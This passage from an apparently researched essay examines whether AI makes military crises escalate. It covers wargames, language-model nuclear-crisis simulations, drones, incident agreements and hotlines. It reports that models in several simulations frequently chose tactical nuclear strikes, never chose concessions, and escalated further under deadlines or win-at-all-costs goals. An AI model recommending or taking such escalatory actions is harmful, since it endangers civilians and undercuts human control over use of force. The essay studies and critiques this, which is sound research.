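CSIS took the result as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but a game this small could easily miss a real effect. If the groups were about equal in size, even a difference of 30 percentage points between them could fall within the margin of error. The organisers had also fixed the rival's moves in advance, so the game could not show whether two automated forces would drive each other to escalate. The game tested whether uncertainty about a rival's AI makes experienced people more aggressive, and found no sign that it does.

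Automation can also serve as a deliberate threat. Players in the RAND game changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. Experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), suggest that a nuclear threat may be more credible when an automated system backs it, because leaders then have less control over whether it is carried out. An opponent who sees such a system switched on has to work out whether its owner is bluffing, preparing to attack or saving time.

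### What language models do in simulated crises

Most of the recent figures on escalation come from large language models, not from policies trained on simulated battles. A language model learns mainly from text, including histories of wars and books on nuclear strategy, and developers then train it further to give useful answers. It has usually never flown a simulated aircraft, and a dogfighting policy has no representation of treaties or allies, so the escalation rate of one can't be used to estimate that of the other.

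In an early study by Rivera and colleagues (2024), five models played the leaders of invented countries. All five showed statistically significant escalation at the start, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear actions were rare.

Payne simulated longer crises between two nuclear powers. Three models played 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. They picked from 30 written options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

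| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14%, both times through a simulated accident |

The percentages appear to be based on only 14 appearances per model, so a single game changes them by 7 points. A more robust result is that no model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Deadlines also had a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

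In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, report a different result. The models in their border crisis set their own aims and wrote their moves freely. The two sides avoided war, and did so again after one received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models began using nuclear weapons.

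This fits the argument that a goal of winning, with no value placed on peace, encourages escalation. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's both in its goals and in how models chose their moves, since his models chose from a menu. League and Dawson say they do not know which difference mattered, and they propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario to find out.

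A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), asked eight models single questions instead of playing out a crisis, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model had to recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The models recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

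The gap between under 2 per cent and Payne's 64 to 86 per cent shows how strongly the set-up affects the result. Payne counted whether a model used a nuclear weapon at any point in a long game. A player with an independent 2 per cent chance of using one on each turn would do so at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. This explains only part of the gap. The models, options and scenarios also differed.

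Jensen and colleagues asked the models every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real strategies. The language of the prompt can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

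*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulates a dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) contains the experiment closest to the shoot-first game. Models repeatedly choose between "attack" and "do nothing", and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. Adding a third player raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points.

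It is unclear whether people would have been calmer than the models, because none of the nuclear studies above compared the two in the same scenarios. Jensen and colleagues report that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in an earlier game about a crisis between the United States and China. But human players escalate too. CSIS's *The Coming Storm*, on wargames about the war in Ukraine, reports that most participants felt a pull to escalate even though they expected little advantage from it.

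The main lesson for learned tactics is about testing, because the same model can look restrained or reckless depending on its goal, deadline and list of options. A learned policy has an explicit goal in its reward function, which makes it even more important to test what happens when that goal conflicts with keeping the peace. Testers would also need to include crises that can end without a shot, since a policy tested only in battles has no opportunity to show restraint.

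### How machines might calm a crisis

When a country loses an uncrewed aircraft, nobody aboard dies, so its government can more easily choose not to retaliate. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due, saying that the expected 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. He might have decided differently if a crew had died.

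Losses that kill no one could also tempt an opponent to attack more often. Suppose that shooting down a crewed aircraft leads to war 5 per cent of the time and shooting down an uncrewed one 1 per cent. The total risk still rises if opponents shoot down more than five uncrewed aircraft for every crewed one they would have shot down. In the RAND game, attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft came before the attacks that killed people. Wong and colleagues also suggest that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because an attacker knows that deaths would be harder to ignore.

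A policy doesn't feel fear or anger, either. The crew of the Vincennes mistook an airliner for a fighter during a gun battle, and stress may have contributed. Software would not make a mistake for that reason. But it can still shoot first, as the policy in the game does, because its choice depends on the payoffs it trained with.

Written rules can lead to war as well. In July 1914, the German chancellor ordered the army to carry out its mobilisation plan while his diplomats were trying to keep Britain out of the war. The plan required troops to cross into Belgium at once to seize the railway junction at Liège, and Britain had a treaty commitment to defend Belgium. People had written the plan and could read it, but the chancellor did not know what it contained. As Morgan and colleagues point out, only the German army could have explained this requirement to him.

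History also gives some reason to doubt that incidents easily become wars. Foreign Affairs' *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024) argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have begun without leaders' authorisation. Leaders often show restraint after an incident. This weakens the argument from speed in particular, since governments still have time to decide what a clash means even if it lasted only seconds. However, people controlled nearly all the weapons in these past crises, and leaders can hold back only if the fighting stops long enough for them to do so.

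### Hotlines and rules for encounters

Different kinds of escalation call for different measures. Threats of retaliation may deter a leader from escalating deliberately, but they can't influence one who doesn't realise that an action will escalate the conflict. Morgan and colleagues argue that the way to prevent inadvertent escalation is to make the thresholds clear. This is difficult because a government may be reluctant to reveal what it fears most. To prevent accidents, forces have to manage their own units and weapons carefully.

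Incident agreements set rules for encounters between armed forces. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their ships would not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other. The United States and China adopted non-binding rules for encounters between ships in 2014 and added rules for aircraft encounters in 2015. Such rules suit software fairly well because designers can turn a minimum distance or a ban on pointing a targeting radar into a limit that a monitor enforces.

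The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers the existing rules of the road inadequate, ambiguous or inapplicable to uncrewed ships and aircraft. It ran a tabletop game with the Hoover Institution in which expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for these craft, even if China refused to do so or broke a promise to follow them (Breaking Defense, 2024).

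In the shoot-first game, one side's restraint is not enough if the other ignores the cost of war. But if both governments take that cost into account, a side that flies predictably lowers the other's estimate of the chance of attack, perhaps from above 0.6 to below it. Each side therefore has a reason to fly predictably even if the other does not, although an opponent who knows the rules it follows can exploit them.

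An agreement about the software would be much harder to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that nobody has a method for verifying that an advanced model will not make catastrophically escalatory decisions. A country could also show inspectors one policy and load another the next day. Rules about distances and radar use avoid this problem because the other side can observe violations directly.

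A hotline, like the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, helps once something has gone wrong. If an uncrewed aircraft fires by mistake, its government can say so, recall the other aircraft and offer evidence. To be convincing, it would have to know quickly what happened. Engineers may be able to find a fault in a written rule within hours, but if the aircraft was following a learned policy, they may be able to say only that it was not supposed to fire. In that case, grounding every aircraft with the same software may be more persuasive than an explanation.

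By late 2026, the broadest commitments concerned nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, had said in some form that people would remain in control of decisions to use them. The UN talks on autonomous weapons were set to continue without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Even a binding agreement might not cover an aircraft whose manoeuvring is controlled entirely by a learned policy, as long as a person approves each shot.
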